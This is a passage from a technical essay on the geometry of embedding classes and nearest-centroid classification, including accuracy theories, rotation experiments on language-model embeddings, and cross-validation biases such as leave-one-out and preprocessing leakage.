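This method works less well with centroid probes. When Ying and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe as the reference, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.79, because the derivation assumes a reference close to the LDA direction. The method also needs labelled data from the second dataset, and anyone who has that data could test the probe on it directly.

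Comparing an embedding with a centroid requires $\Sigma^{-1}$ in place of the $\Sigma$ in the formula for probes. That formula discounts coordinates that hardly vary, because they have little effect on a probe's scores. Between embeddings, the coordinates that vary a lot need discounting, because they produce large differences that may mean nothing. Using $\Sigma^{-1}$ is equivalent to whitening the centred data and then taking the ordinary cosine. According to Ying and colleagues, the name "Mahalanobis cosine" comes from a 2003 face-recognition system that worked on whitened data. In the worked example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the test point has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.76 with A and −0.76 with B, in agreement with LDA.

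The drawback is that researchers have to estimate the covariance. For embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from a few hundred examples cannot be inverted. Researchers therefore shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The strongest shrinkage in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* sets every correlation between coordinates to zero and keeps only the variances, which can discard too much information. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variances in their comparison of probes, $R^2$ on general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002, while a milder form of shrinkage left it at 0.936.

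## What the accuracy reveals about geometry

A nearest-centroid classifier uses only the average of each class, but its accuracy also depends on how the examples spread around that average. Spread causes errors mainly when it runs towards another class, so a class that varies widely in unrelated directions can produce fewer errors than one that varies less but mostly towards a neighbour. Two theories give formulas for this effect, one for pairs of classes with few training examples and one for hundreds of classes with many training examples.

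### Two classes and a few examples

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) asked how a brain or an image network could learn a new category from a few pictures. They analysed the Euclidean nearest-centroid rule. For two classes, this rule gives the same labels as the cosine rule if the midpoint between the centroids is first subtracted from every embedding.

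Suppose each centroid averages $m$ training examples, and the test examples all come from class $a$. The share that the rule wrongly gives to class $b$ is $H(\text{SNR}_a)$, where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 means 50% errors, 1 means 16%, and 2 means 2.3%. Leaving out minor terms, the ratio is

$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac12\cdot\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2}{m}+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}}.$$

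The signal, $\|\Delta x_0\|^2$, is the squared distance between the true centroids divided by $R_a^2$, where the radius $R_a$ is the root-mean-square distance of class $a$'s examples from their centroid. Because only the ratio matters, moving the centroids apart has the same effect as shrinking both classes.

The other term in the numerator is a bias against the wider class. The mean squared distance between an average of $m$ examples and the true centroid is $R^2/m$, so the wider class's estimated centroid tends to lie further from every test example, including those of its own class. This bias shrinks as $m$ grows. Sorscher and colleagues used embeddings from ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to tell two kinds of flower apart after one training picture of each. The rule labelled 87% of the prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

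The denominator represents the noise. Its first part, $1/(D_a m)$, comes from chance resemblance between a test example and the training examples averaged to form the centroid of class $a$. $D_a$ is the effective dimension, the number of directions along which the class varies appreciably. When there are many such directions, two random deviations from a centroid are nearly at right angles, so chance resemblance adds less noise.

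The remaining parts measure how much of the spread lies along the line between the centroids. $U_a$ lists the directions in which class $a$ varies, each scaled by the square root of its share of the class's variance. This makes $\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2$ equal to the signal times the share of the variance of class $a$ that lies along that line. $U_b$ does the same for class $b$. (The published definition scales directions by their radii relative to the average radius. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, found that simulated errors then fell below the predicted minimum, and attributed the gap to a factor of $1/D$, which shares of variance supply.)

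To see the formula at work, let both classes have a radius of 10 and an effective dimension of 50, with centroids 5 apart. One percent of each class's variance lies along the line between the centroids, and each centroid averages five examples. The signal is 25/100 = 0.25, the bias is zero, and each overlap is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. Then

$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac{0.5\times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.02/5+0.0025/5+0.0025}}=\frac{0.125}{0.0837}=1.49,$$

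which gives an accuracy of 93.2%. A typical example lies twice as far from its own centroid as the other centroid does, and the rule still does well, because almost all of that distance is in directions that do not affect the comparison.

With unlimited training examples, only the last 0.0025 remains under the square root, so the ratio rises to 2.5 and the accuracy reaches its limit of 99.4%. The boundary is 2.5 from each centroid and the standard deviation along the line is 1, so a few test examples still fall on the wrong side.

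Unequal widths can reduce accuracy more than any of the noise terms. If class $b$ had half the variance of class $a$, the bias would be −0.1 and accuracy on class $a$ would drop from 93% to roughly 82%.

The formula in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes one of the terms omitted here. The term measures how much the two classes vary along the same directions, and if they have identical covariance, it is as large as the dimension term. It may well be that large for language model embeddings, where classes often share a few dominant directions of variation. In the worked case, including it would lower accuracy from 93% to 88%.

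Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on every pair among 1,000 image categories that ResNet50 had not seen in training, and on recordings from 168 sites in the visual cortex of macaques. The predicted errors closely matched the measured errors in both tests, although real classes are not the neat ellipsoids the theory assumes. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to embeddings from several layers of LLaMA-3-8B and from an OpenAI text-embedding model.

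### Effective dimension

The effective dimension in the formula is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the class along its $i$-th principal axis (the axes run at right angles, each along the greatest variance that remains), then

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Four axes with equal variances give $D=4$. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give $D=1.06$, since nearly all the variation is along one axis. $D$ does not depend on which way the axes point, so two classes with the same effective dimension can differ greatly in how hard they are to classify.

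A higher effective dimension helps only when the centroids are noisy, and it drops out of the formula when examples are unlimited. For some other tasks it does harm. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast the few-example result with the theory of capacity, which describes how many classes a flat boundary can split into two randomly chosen groups. That number is roughly inversely proportional to a related measure of dimension.

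The estimate also depends on how the researcher measures it. When someone records only $M$ randomly chosen coordinates, Sorscher and colleagues find that

$$\frac{1}{D(M)}=\frac{1}{D_\infty}+\frac{1}{M},$$

where $D_\infty$ is the value with arbitrarily many coordinates. They estimate $D_\infty$ at about 35 for image categories in ResNet50, whose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates. Measuring just 35 of those coordinates would give about 17.5. The number of examples sets a limit too, because 20 examples of a class vary along at most 19 directions, whatever the class is really like.

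### Hundreds of classes

With many classes, an example is classified correctly only if it scores higher on its own class's centroid than on every other, and the total error is not just the sum of the pairwise errors. Avidan and colleagues developed a theory for this case and tested it on 36 image, audio and language models. They applied the cosine rule after rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which also removes the shared mean.

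They write an example of class $k$ as $x=c_k+\delta x$, its centroid plus a deviation, and define two quantities:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta x\|^2}{\|c_k\|^2},\qquad \sigma_\mu^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\delta x\cdot\hat c_\mu)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta x\|^2}.$$

This radius $R$ is measured relative to the centroid's length, unlike the plain width $R_a$ in the few-shot formula. A radius of 2 means that examples typically lie twice as far from their centroid as the centroid lies from the origin. The quantity $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the share of the class's variance along the direction of centroid $\mu$, which may be the class's own centroid or that of another class.

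The simplest assumption is that nothing lines up with anything. In this isotropic model, each of the $N$ coordinates of a centroid is an independent normal draw with variance 1, and each coordinate of a deviation is an independent draw with variance $R^2$. An example's score on its own centroid is then about $u=\sqrt N+Rz$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Its score on any other centroid has mean 0 and variance $R^2+1$. The example has to beat all $P-1$ rivals, so

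$$\text{Acc}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{R^2+1}}\right)^{P-1}\right],$$

with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution.

Accuracy on real embeddings is far lower. The embeddings of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have 5,120 coordinates and a mean class radius of 2.2. With 320 classes, the isotropic formula gives an accuracy indistinguishable from 100%, but the measured accuracy is 57%. The formula would give 57% only if the radius were about 23.

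The radius also doesn't determine how easy a class is to classify. Avidan and colleagues tested DINOv3 7B, an image model, on 1,000 classes of images. The 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3 had accuracies from 61.8% to 99.6%.

### Turning the spread without changing its size

Avidan and colleagues then tested whether the direction of the spread causes the errors. For each class, they chose a random rotation $O_k$ and replaced every example by

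$$x' = c_k + O_k\,\delta x.$$

The rotation turns the cloud about its own centroid, so the centroids, the radius, and the distances between examples of the same class stay the same. The effective dimension also stays the same, since a rotation preserves the variances along the cloud's own axes. The rotation changes only the direction of the spread relative to the centroids.

Errors almost disappeared in all three models. Accuracy rose to 100% (to the nearest tenth of a percent) from 85.5% in DINOv3 7B, and from 54% and 55% in the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

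An effect this large is expected in several thousand dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, about 3.5% of a class's variance lies along the direction of its hardest rival's centroid. After a random rotation, the expected share along any direction is 1/4,096, or 0.02%. Multiplying the square root of each share by the radius gives the spread towards the rival, which falls from about 0.40 of the centroid's length to 0.03. The true class leads that rival by 0.49 on average on the same scale, so variation often cancels the lead when the spread is 0.40 but almost never does when it is 0.03.

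A second rotation turned each class about the origin, which also scrambled the angles between centroids, but it made very little further difference. Most errors in these models therefore occur only when a class's embeddings spread towards other centroids. The amount of spread and the positions of the centroids are not enough to cause them.

### The centroid-aligned model

To predict accuracy from real geometry, Avidan and colleagues replace the isotropic assumption with measured alignments. Dividing all scores by the length of the true centroid, an example of class $k$ scores $1+R\sigma_k s_k$ on its own centroid and $g_\mu+R\sigma_\mu s_\mu$ on a rival's. Here $g_\mu$ is the cosine similarity of the two centroids, and the $s$ terms are the example's deviations along each centroid direction, in standard deviations. Take an example that lies $z$ standard deviations out along its own centroid.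 If the deviations follow a bell curve, its lead over rival $\mu$ has mean $\ell_\mu$ and variance $\tau_\mu^2$, where

$$\ell_\mu=(1-g_\mu)+Rz\,(\sigma_k-\rho_\mu\sigma_\mu),\qquad \tau_\mu^2=(R\sigma_\mu)^2(1-\rho_\mu^2),$$

and $\rho_\mu$ is the correlation between $s_k$ and $s_\mu$. The probability of beating that rival is $\Phi(\ell_\mu/\tau_\mu)$, and the accuracy for class $k$ is the average over $z$ of the product across rivals:

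$$\text{Acc}_k=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{\mu}\Phi(\ell_\mu/\tau_\mu)\Big].$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given $z$, the rivals' scores are independent.

The product has to include only the 20 or so rivals with the largest $\sigma_\mu$. These rivals are often related in meaning. For "forest" in Qwen3-32B, the top five are "park", "garden", "grass", "world" and "sky".

As $R$ grows, everything in $\ell_\mu$ and $\tau_\mu$ grows in proportion except the fixed lead $1-g_\mu$, so accuracy settles at a level that depends only on how the spread is aligned. This explains why accuracy stayed well above chance when Avidan and colleagues inflated the deviations until the centroids' own contribution was negligible. It levelled off at 39% in DINOv3 7B, where chance is 0.1%, and at 10.7% in Qwen3-8B, where chance is 0.3%. Much of the spread runs along the class's own centroid, so examples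 on the far side of the centroid still point to the right class. Those on the near side point away from it, which is why even a perfectly aligned spread could reach only about 50% in this limit.

Without a fitted correction, the theory predicts an average accuracy of 58.3% for the 14 models that predict the next word, but the measured average is 52.2%. This is probably because extreme deviations are more common than in a normal distribution, and a prediction depends on the highest-scoring competing class. Avidan and colleagues therefore multiply every radius in a model by a common factor $\lambda$, chosen to fit the measured class accuracies. For these models, $\lambda$ averages 1.11.

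The close match in average accuracy after fitting (52.4%) is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The differences between classes are a better test, because one number per model cannot be tuned to hundreds of classes. Predicted and measured class accuracies correlate at about 0.95, with a typical error of 7.5 percentage points, down from 9.6 before fitting. Across all 36 models, the fitted factor also has a correlation of 0.90 with a direct measure of how common extreme deviations are, so it is probably correcting for them.

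### Larger models, wider classes

Reading accuracy as tightness can be misleading, as the Qwen3 family shows. For the next-word task on TinyStories, which has 320 word classes, Avidan and colleagues used the layer of each model where the centroid rule worked best. In the table, an asterisk marks the average value for each class's hardest rival, the one with the largest $\sigma_\mu$.

| Model | Mean radius $R$ | $\sigma_k/\sigma^*$ | $\sigma^*$ | $g^*$ | $\rho^*$ | Accuracy |
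|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.241 | 0.576 | 0.515 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.05 | 0.98 | 0.202 | 0.526 | 0.463 | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.20 | 1.01 | 0.175 | 0.503 | 0.451 | 56.6% |

Accuracy rises from 41% to 57% even though the classes become wider relative to their centroids. The direction of the spread and the angle between competing centroids both improve.

These averages give a rough estimate of how much the centroid directions and the spread each contribute. Against the hardest rival alone, the true class leads by $1-g^*$ on average, and the standard deviation of that lead is $R\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma^{*2}-2\rho^*\sigma_k\sigma^*}$. From the smallest model to the largest, the lead grows from 0.42 to 0.50 and its standard deviation falls from 0.44 to 0.41, despite the larger radius. Accuracy against that one rival would rise from 83% to 89%. About two-thirds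 of the improvement in the ratio of the lead to its standard deviation comes from the centroids pointing in less similar directions, and the rest comes from the change in spread. So although the angles between centroids cause few errors by themselves, they matter when the spread points towards rivals.

Among the last seven layers of Qwen3-32B, the final layer has the smallest mean radius and the lowest accuracy. The mean radius shrinks steadily from 2.40 at layer 58 to 2.10 at layer 64. Accuracy rises from 52.1% at layer 58 to 56.6% at layer 61, then falls to 47.0% at layer 64. In that final layer, the spread along a class's own centroid is only three-quarters of the spread along the centroid of its hardest rival.

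### One accuracy, several geometries

The formulas contain several quantities, so a single accuracy cannot determine any of them. In the worked example from the few-shot theory, accuracy is 93.2% with five training examples per class, and each of four different changes raises it to 96.4%.

| Change | Centroid distance | Radius | Effective dimension | Variance along the line | Accuracy, 5 examples | Accuracy, unlimited examples |
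|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 50 | 1% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| Centroids further apart | 5.64 | 10 | 50 | 1% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Tighter classes | 5 | 8.86 | 50 | 1% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| More directions of spread | 5 | 10 | 110 | 1% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| Spread turned off the line | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.27% | 96.4% | over 99.99% |

Accuracy can rise from 93.2% to 96.4% without the classes becoming better separated. In two of the four cases, neither the distance between the centroids nor the width of the classes has changed.

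This happens in real networks too. DINOv3 7B and ViT-H+, a smaller model from the same family, both score 85.5% on the 1,000 image categories. The larger model has wider classes (a mean radius of 1.50, against 1.29), but less of each class's spread is in the direction of the class it is most easily confused with.

St-Yves and colleagues estimated the geometry of picture categories from brain scans of eight people and from the layers of image networks. Accuracy improved similarly in both, but for different reasons. In the brain, visual areas with higher accuracy had centroids further apart relative to the width of the classes. Across the early and middle layers of the networks, accuracy rose because the effective dimension did. Relative centroid distance and effective dimension also tended to move in opposite directions, so a gain in one often hid a loss in the other.

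Based on the table, repeating the classification with different numbers of training examples would be a useful extra measurement, and it takes little compute. A gain from higher effective dimension appears with five examples and disappears with thousands, while a gain from rotating the spread within each class away from the line between the centroids remains.

Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, used a similar idea on models of neural recordings. They trained 400 models on data from a known four-state process. Many predicted the data almost equally well, though some contained states that the real process lacked. When Dabholkar and Barak refitted the final prediction step on only six trials, the models with these extra states did worse.

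In the table, moving the centroids apart and tightening the classes give identical results at every sample size, so this approach cannot distinguish between them. Doing so requires measuring distances and radii directly, on a scale that is comparable across both sets of embeddings.

Estimated distances need a correction because sampling error inflates them. In the worked case, the true squared distance between the centroids is 25, but the squared distance between two five-example averages is 25 + 20 + 20 = 65 on average, because the sampling error in each average adds 20. To avoid this, the researcher splits the examples into two separate sets, computes the difference between the class averages in each set, and takes the dot product of the two difference vectors. The errors in the two sets are independent, so they add nothing to the dot product on average.

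The direction of the spread must be measured separately, for example as the share of each class's variance along the lines to its main rivals. Rotating the deviations, as Avidan and colleagues did, is a quick check. If accuracy rises to nearly 100%, the direction of the spread was causing the errors. If accuracy barely changes, the classes are too wide or too close together for their orientation to matter much.

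### Classes that centroids cannot separate

Spread in the embeddings along the line between two centroids causes the nearest-centroid rule to make errors. A trained linear classifier can avoid some of these errors by tilting its boundary, so the accuracy gap between the two classifiers is a rough indication of how much information the class averages miss. Avidan and colleagues measured an average gap of 6.3 percentage points in models that predict the next word and 12.1 points in models that fill in a masked word. The two classifiers also disagreed more about which classes were hard in the masked-word models, and Avidan and colleagues do not know what additional structure the trained classifier uses there.

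As in the earlier four-point example, the centroid rule fails when two classes have the same average. Suppose both are centred on the same point and spread evenly over 50 directions, but one has a radius of 10 and the other 20. The signal is then zero. With only a few training examples, the bias term also makes the rule assign most examples of the wide class to the narrow one. No other linear classifier can do much better than chance, because any flat boundary cuts through both classes.

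Yet the classes are easy to tell apart by distance from the centre. In 50 dimensions, the squared distance is around 100 for nearly all examples of the narrow class and around 400 for nearly all examples of the wide class. A threshold at 180 would classify more than 99.9% of examples correctly.

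## Testing on examples the centroids have not seen

A nearest-centroid classifier has no weights to tune, but it still needs to be tested on examples that were not used to compute its centroids. Testing it on the same examples is called resubstitution. This gives an error rate that is too low, as *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) explains, because the same data are used to build the classifier and to test it. The danger is obvious with a flexible classifier, since a model could score perfectly by repeating the labels it had just seen, as scikit-learn's user guide *Cross-validation* points out. A nearest-centroid classifier cannot memorise labels in this way, but each example is part of the average it is compared with, which is almost as bad in high dimensions.

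### An example inside its own centroid

The dot product between an example $h_i$ and the centroid of its own class, an average of $n$ examples, splits into two parts:

$$h_i\cdot c_k=\frac{\|h_i\|^2}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}h_i\cdot h_j .$$

The sum measures how much the example resembles the rest of its class, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term $\|h_i\|^2/n$ appears because the example was included in its own class's average, and it raises the example's score for that class but not for any other.

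Suppose there are two classes of 10 examples with labels assigned at random, and the embeddings have 4,096 coordinates that vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. The squared length of an embedding is then about 4,096, so the bonus is about 410. Chance resemblance to the other 19 examples makes the gap between the two scores vary with a standard deviation of 28. The bonus is 14.7 times that, so the rule classifies practically every example correctly even though the labels are random. Dividing by the centroids' lengths doesn't help, because the two lengths are nearly equal.

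In general, the accuracy on random labels is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n-1}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension.

| Examples per class | Accuracy on random labels, $D=50$ | Accuracy on random labels, $D=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 50 | 76% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 67% |

A single example among a thousand hardly moves the centroid, but it moves it straight towards itself, which inflates accuracy when that same example is tested. The inflation is negligible only when examples are plentiful relative to the effective dimension $D$. Bringing it below one percentage point takes about $800D$ examples per class, or 40,000 when $D$ is 50. Real embeddings are probably closer to the $D=50$ column than to the other one, since their variation tends to be concentrated in relatively few directions. Even there, accuracy is still inflated by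 six points with 1,000 examples per class. The inflation also grows with $D$, so it would favour a full embedding over a small subspace of it.

### Ways of holding examples out

The remedy is to compute the centroids without the examples under test. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into $k$ parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn with centroids built from the others. Every example gets tested once. Leave-one-out, which *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* traces to Lachenbruch and Mickey in 1968, is the extreme case in which each fold is a single example. For centroids it is almost free, because there is no need to compute the average again. Taking $h_i$ out of its class gives

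$$c_k^{(-i)}=\frac{n\,c_k-h_i}{n-1}.$$

Holding out more examples makes the centroids noisier, so cross-validation slightly understates the accuracy of centroids computed from the full dataset. For the earlier worked case (centroids 5 apart, radius 10, effective dimension 50), the few-shot formula gives an accuracy of 96.5% with centroids from all ten examples per class. This falls to 96.1% with ten folds (nine training examples per class), 95.7% with five folds (eight), and 93.2% with two folds (five).

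Random folds can also end up with different mixtures of classes. Stratified cross-validation keeps the class proportions as similar as possible in every fold, which matters more for centroids than one might expect, as discussed below. Grouped cross-validation keeps related examples together, so that all the sentences about one person, or all the recordings of one sentence, are entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Software cannot determine which examples count as related, so the researcher has to decide based on the data.

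### Relatives in the training set

*Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2023) studies vectors that represent whole languages. Several earlier studies had trained networks on many languages at once, given each language its own vector, and found that classifiers could predict grammatical features from the vectors, such as whether the object comes before or after the verb. But Dutch resembles German in vocabulary as well as grammar. If German is in the training set, a classifier can get Dutch right from this overall similarity alone.

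To rule out such help when predicting a feature of one language, they excluded from training every language in the same family, every language from the same large geographic area, and any language that might have influenced it through long-distance contact. They drew one language per family for each training set, so that large families could not dominate, and repeated the sampling 401 times. For comparison, they ran a naive version that kept related languages in the training set.

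The most telling comparison used two sets of vectors that by design contain no direct information about grammar, because they were built only from similarities between words. These scored much higher under the naive scheme than under the strict one, as did vectors from models that predict text character by character. Vectors from a model that predicts whole words predicted the order of object and verb accurately under both schemes, so the strict test did not make everything fail. But most of the vectors, including some in which earlier studies had reported grammatical features, showed no clear sign of them.

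Excluding a test language's relatives from the training data does not remove every shortcut. Two of the models had learned only how words inflect, yet their vectors predicted the order of object and verb moderately well. Östling and Kurfalı found that these predictions more closely matched whether a language mainly uses prefixes or suffixes. The two features are correlated even across unrelated languages, so no choice of folds would have separated them.

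The same thing happens with probes of language models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used probes to detect wrong answers to questions about scientists. On one subset of questions, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.904 for Llama when the questions were split at random, but only 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. Another method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908 on the same subset. A bad split inflates some probes' scores more than others, so it can change which method looks best.

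In the worst case, the related examples are identical. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUCs near 1 on control data that should have been uninformative. The dataset contained duplicate vectors, and random fold assignment had put copies of some vectors in both the training and test sets. Keeping duplicates in the same fold removed the problem.

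Copies can also lower accuracy. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of near-identical prompts with opposite labels. When the split separated the two members of a pair, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. In a centroid classifier, a near-copy in the training set adds roughly $\|h\|^2/n$ to the score of the copy's class, the same bonus as in resubstitution, so a copy with the opposite label raises the score of the wrong class.

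### Why leave-one-out can fall below chance

Leave-one-out uses as much training data as possible, but it treats the classes unequally. When the held-out example comes from class A, A's centroid averages $n-1$ examples and B's averages $n$. The correct class therefore always has the noisier centroid, because it averages fewer examples.

Let $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ be the total variance within a class, which is the square of the radius in the few-shot formula. As in that formula, an average of $m$ examples has an expected squared distance of $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/m$ from the true mean. If the two classes have the same true mean, the held-out example is therefore further from its own centroid, in expected squared distance, by

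$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n-1}-\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n(n-1)} .$$

Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*, derived the general form of this bias for normally distributed classes of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$, along with the noise in the comparison. Setting $N_1=n-1$ and $N_2=n$ gives the leave-one-out accuracy of the Euclidean rule when the classes do not differ:

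$$\text{Acc}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{D}{n(n-1)(2n-1)}}\right).$$

With ten examples per class and 4,096 effective dimensions, this is about 22% instead of 50%. With 50 examples per class, it is about 47%. The bias shrinks quickly because it depends on roughly the cube of $n$. It is also much smaller when variation is concentrated in few dimensions. At an effective dimension of 50, ten examples per class give 47% and five give 40%.

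The bias can also hide a real difference between classes, which is more worrying than a score below chance because it is harder to notice. With ten examples per class and 4,096 effective dimensions, leave-one-out gives 50% accuracy on classes that would give about 76% with equal training sets.

Cosine similarity removes the bias to first order if the true mean of the embeddings is zero. The own-class centroid is still longer on average, but cosine similarity divides by length, and a held-out embedding's expected dot product with either unit-length centroid is zero.

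A large shared mean brings the effect back, because noise tilts each centroid away from the shared direction. The noisier centroid tilts further, so every embedding has a slightly lower cosine with it. Sun and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.346 in Llama-3.1-8B. With a shared mean large enough to produce that average, ten examples per class and 4,096 effective dimensions, accuracy would be about 26%.

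Whether centring is enough depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. The table shows the approximate accuracy of the cosine rule on random labels, again with ten examples per class and 4,096 effective dimensions.

| Mean subtracted | Leave-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean of the training examples | 50% |
| Midpoint between the two training centroids | 22% |
| Mean of all examples, including the held-out one | 77% |

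The midpoint gives 22% because it makes the cosine rule identical to the Euclidean rule. The 77% is more surprising, because no step uses the held-out label. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two classes of two examples, whose four vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. After subtracting the mean of all four, a held-out example has the same negative dot product with its one remaining classmate as with the other class's centroid. But the classmate's vector is longer than that centroid, because the centroid averages two examples. Dividing by length therefore gives a cosine of −0.33 with the correct class and −0.58 with the wrong one, so the rule picks the correct class every time.

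All three rows become 50% if both classes have the same number of training examples in every fold, because a held-out example is then equally likely to be closer to either centroid when the labels carry no information. If the classes are the same size, the simplest way to do this is to hold out one example of each class at a time.

Stratification is not enough when the classes themselves differ in size, because it preserves the imbalance. With 20 examples of A, 10 of B and 4,096 effective dimensions, the Euclidean rule assigns nearly everything to A and scores 67% without any information. Taking equal numbers of training examples from each class fixes this but discards data. The alternative is to correct the distances. Watanabe and colleagues subtract an estimate of the bias from the comparison. *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings* (2017)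 describes a rule by Aoshima and Yata that amounts to comparing

$$\|h-c_k\|^2-\frac{\operatorname{tr}S_k}{n_k},$$

where $S_k$ is the estimated covariance of class $k$. Because each class has its own correction, this rule also removes the bias against wider classes that Sorscher and colleagues saw with their flower pictures.

### Distributional bias

Leave-one-out causes a related problem for many other classifiers. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, note that holding out an example changes the class balance of the rest. With $N$ examples labelled 0 or 1, the average training label is lower by $1/(N-1)$ when the held-out label is 1 than when it is 0. The average therefore reveals the held-out label, and a dummy predictor that ignores the features and outputs the negative of that average gets a perfect AUROC on any dataset.

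Real classifiers tend to make the opposite mistake, because their predictions shift towards the average training label. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, Austin and colleagues found an average of 0.23 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour rule were only slightly below chance, at 0.48. Earlier, *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) found that the effect on error rates is severe only in quite restricted situations, and that measures based on ranking are affected more often.

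The centroid rule doesn't use class frequencies. Leaving out an example still makes the training counts unequal, but this hurts the rule by adding noise to one centroid, so it matters in different circumstances. In the simulations in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), leave-one-out was biased downwards on low-dimensional data without signal, and the bias disappeared on high-dimensional data. For Euclidean centroids, the bias gets worse with more effective dimensions.

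Austin and colleagues propose a correction that suits both cases. For each held-out example, they also remove one random training example with the opposite label, so the class balance is the same in every fold. With several classes, they remove one example from each. With this correction, logistic regression averaged an AUROC close to 0.5 on random data. On 49 public datasets, cut down to 50 examples each, the correction raised the median AUROC for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains in four published biomedical analyses were smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021, as one would expect if the bias mostly affects weak signals.

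Adjusting the predictions afterwards is riskier. In the preprint, Austin and colleagues tried rescaling each test prediction by the model's predictions on its own training set. This worked for logistic regression, but for a one-nearest-neighbour rule it produced AUROCs above 0.8 on random data when the classes were very unequal in size. Removing a training example has little downside by comparison. For centroids, it also makes the result easier to interpret than leaving the bias in and relying on shuffled labels to account for it.

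### What belongs inside the training fold

The 77% in the centring table came from centring on the whole dataset before dividing it into folds. Most people would regard this as harmless, and researchers often centre and scale this way because neither step uses labels. Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied three label-free steps in regression problems, including rescaling and choosing the features with the highest variance. Each could bias the cross-validated result substantially, and the bias could go in either direction. With thousands of examples, one held-out vector hardly affects the mean, and the harm is probably tiny. But fitting these steps on the training fold takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to take the risk.

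Steps that use labels are far more dangerous. Suppose a researcher computes the difference between two centroids from all the data, projects every embedding onto that direction, and then cross-validates. In the example with ten random labels per class, the projection already separates the classes almost perfectly, for the same reason that resubstitution did. Cross-validation cannot correct this, because the direction was computed partly from the held-out labels. Any subspace fitted to labels, such as the directions found by LDA or a trained probe, has to be refitted on the training data in each fold. Even a basis fitted without the labels under test needs care when it is fitted to all the data. *ParaGeo* fitted its basis to all eight sentences, including the held-out one.

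Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much this kind of selection inflates accuracy. They generated pure noise with 50 features, kept the features that best separated two arbitrary classes (ten of them, in the simpler of their two methods), and trained classifiers on those. When they selected features and tuned settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50%, most of all in small samples, and the bias was still substantial with 1,000 examples. Moving only the feature selection inside the training fold removed most of the bias, but moving only the tuning did not solve the problem. Vabalas and colleagues also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, and found that studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.70 with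 the logarithm of sample size). Selective publication could produce the same pattern, but this kind of leakage would also contribute.

### Choosing a layer

Running the classifier on each of a language model's dozens of layers and reporting the best score gives a result that is too high, partly because the top-scoring layer is likely to have benefited from chance. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, study this bias for classifier settings in general and find that it tends to be larger when there is no signal.

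If embeddings carry no information about two equally common classes, accuracy on 100 test examples averages 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the accuracies of 32 layers were independent, the highest would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the real average would be lower, but still above 50%.

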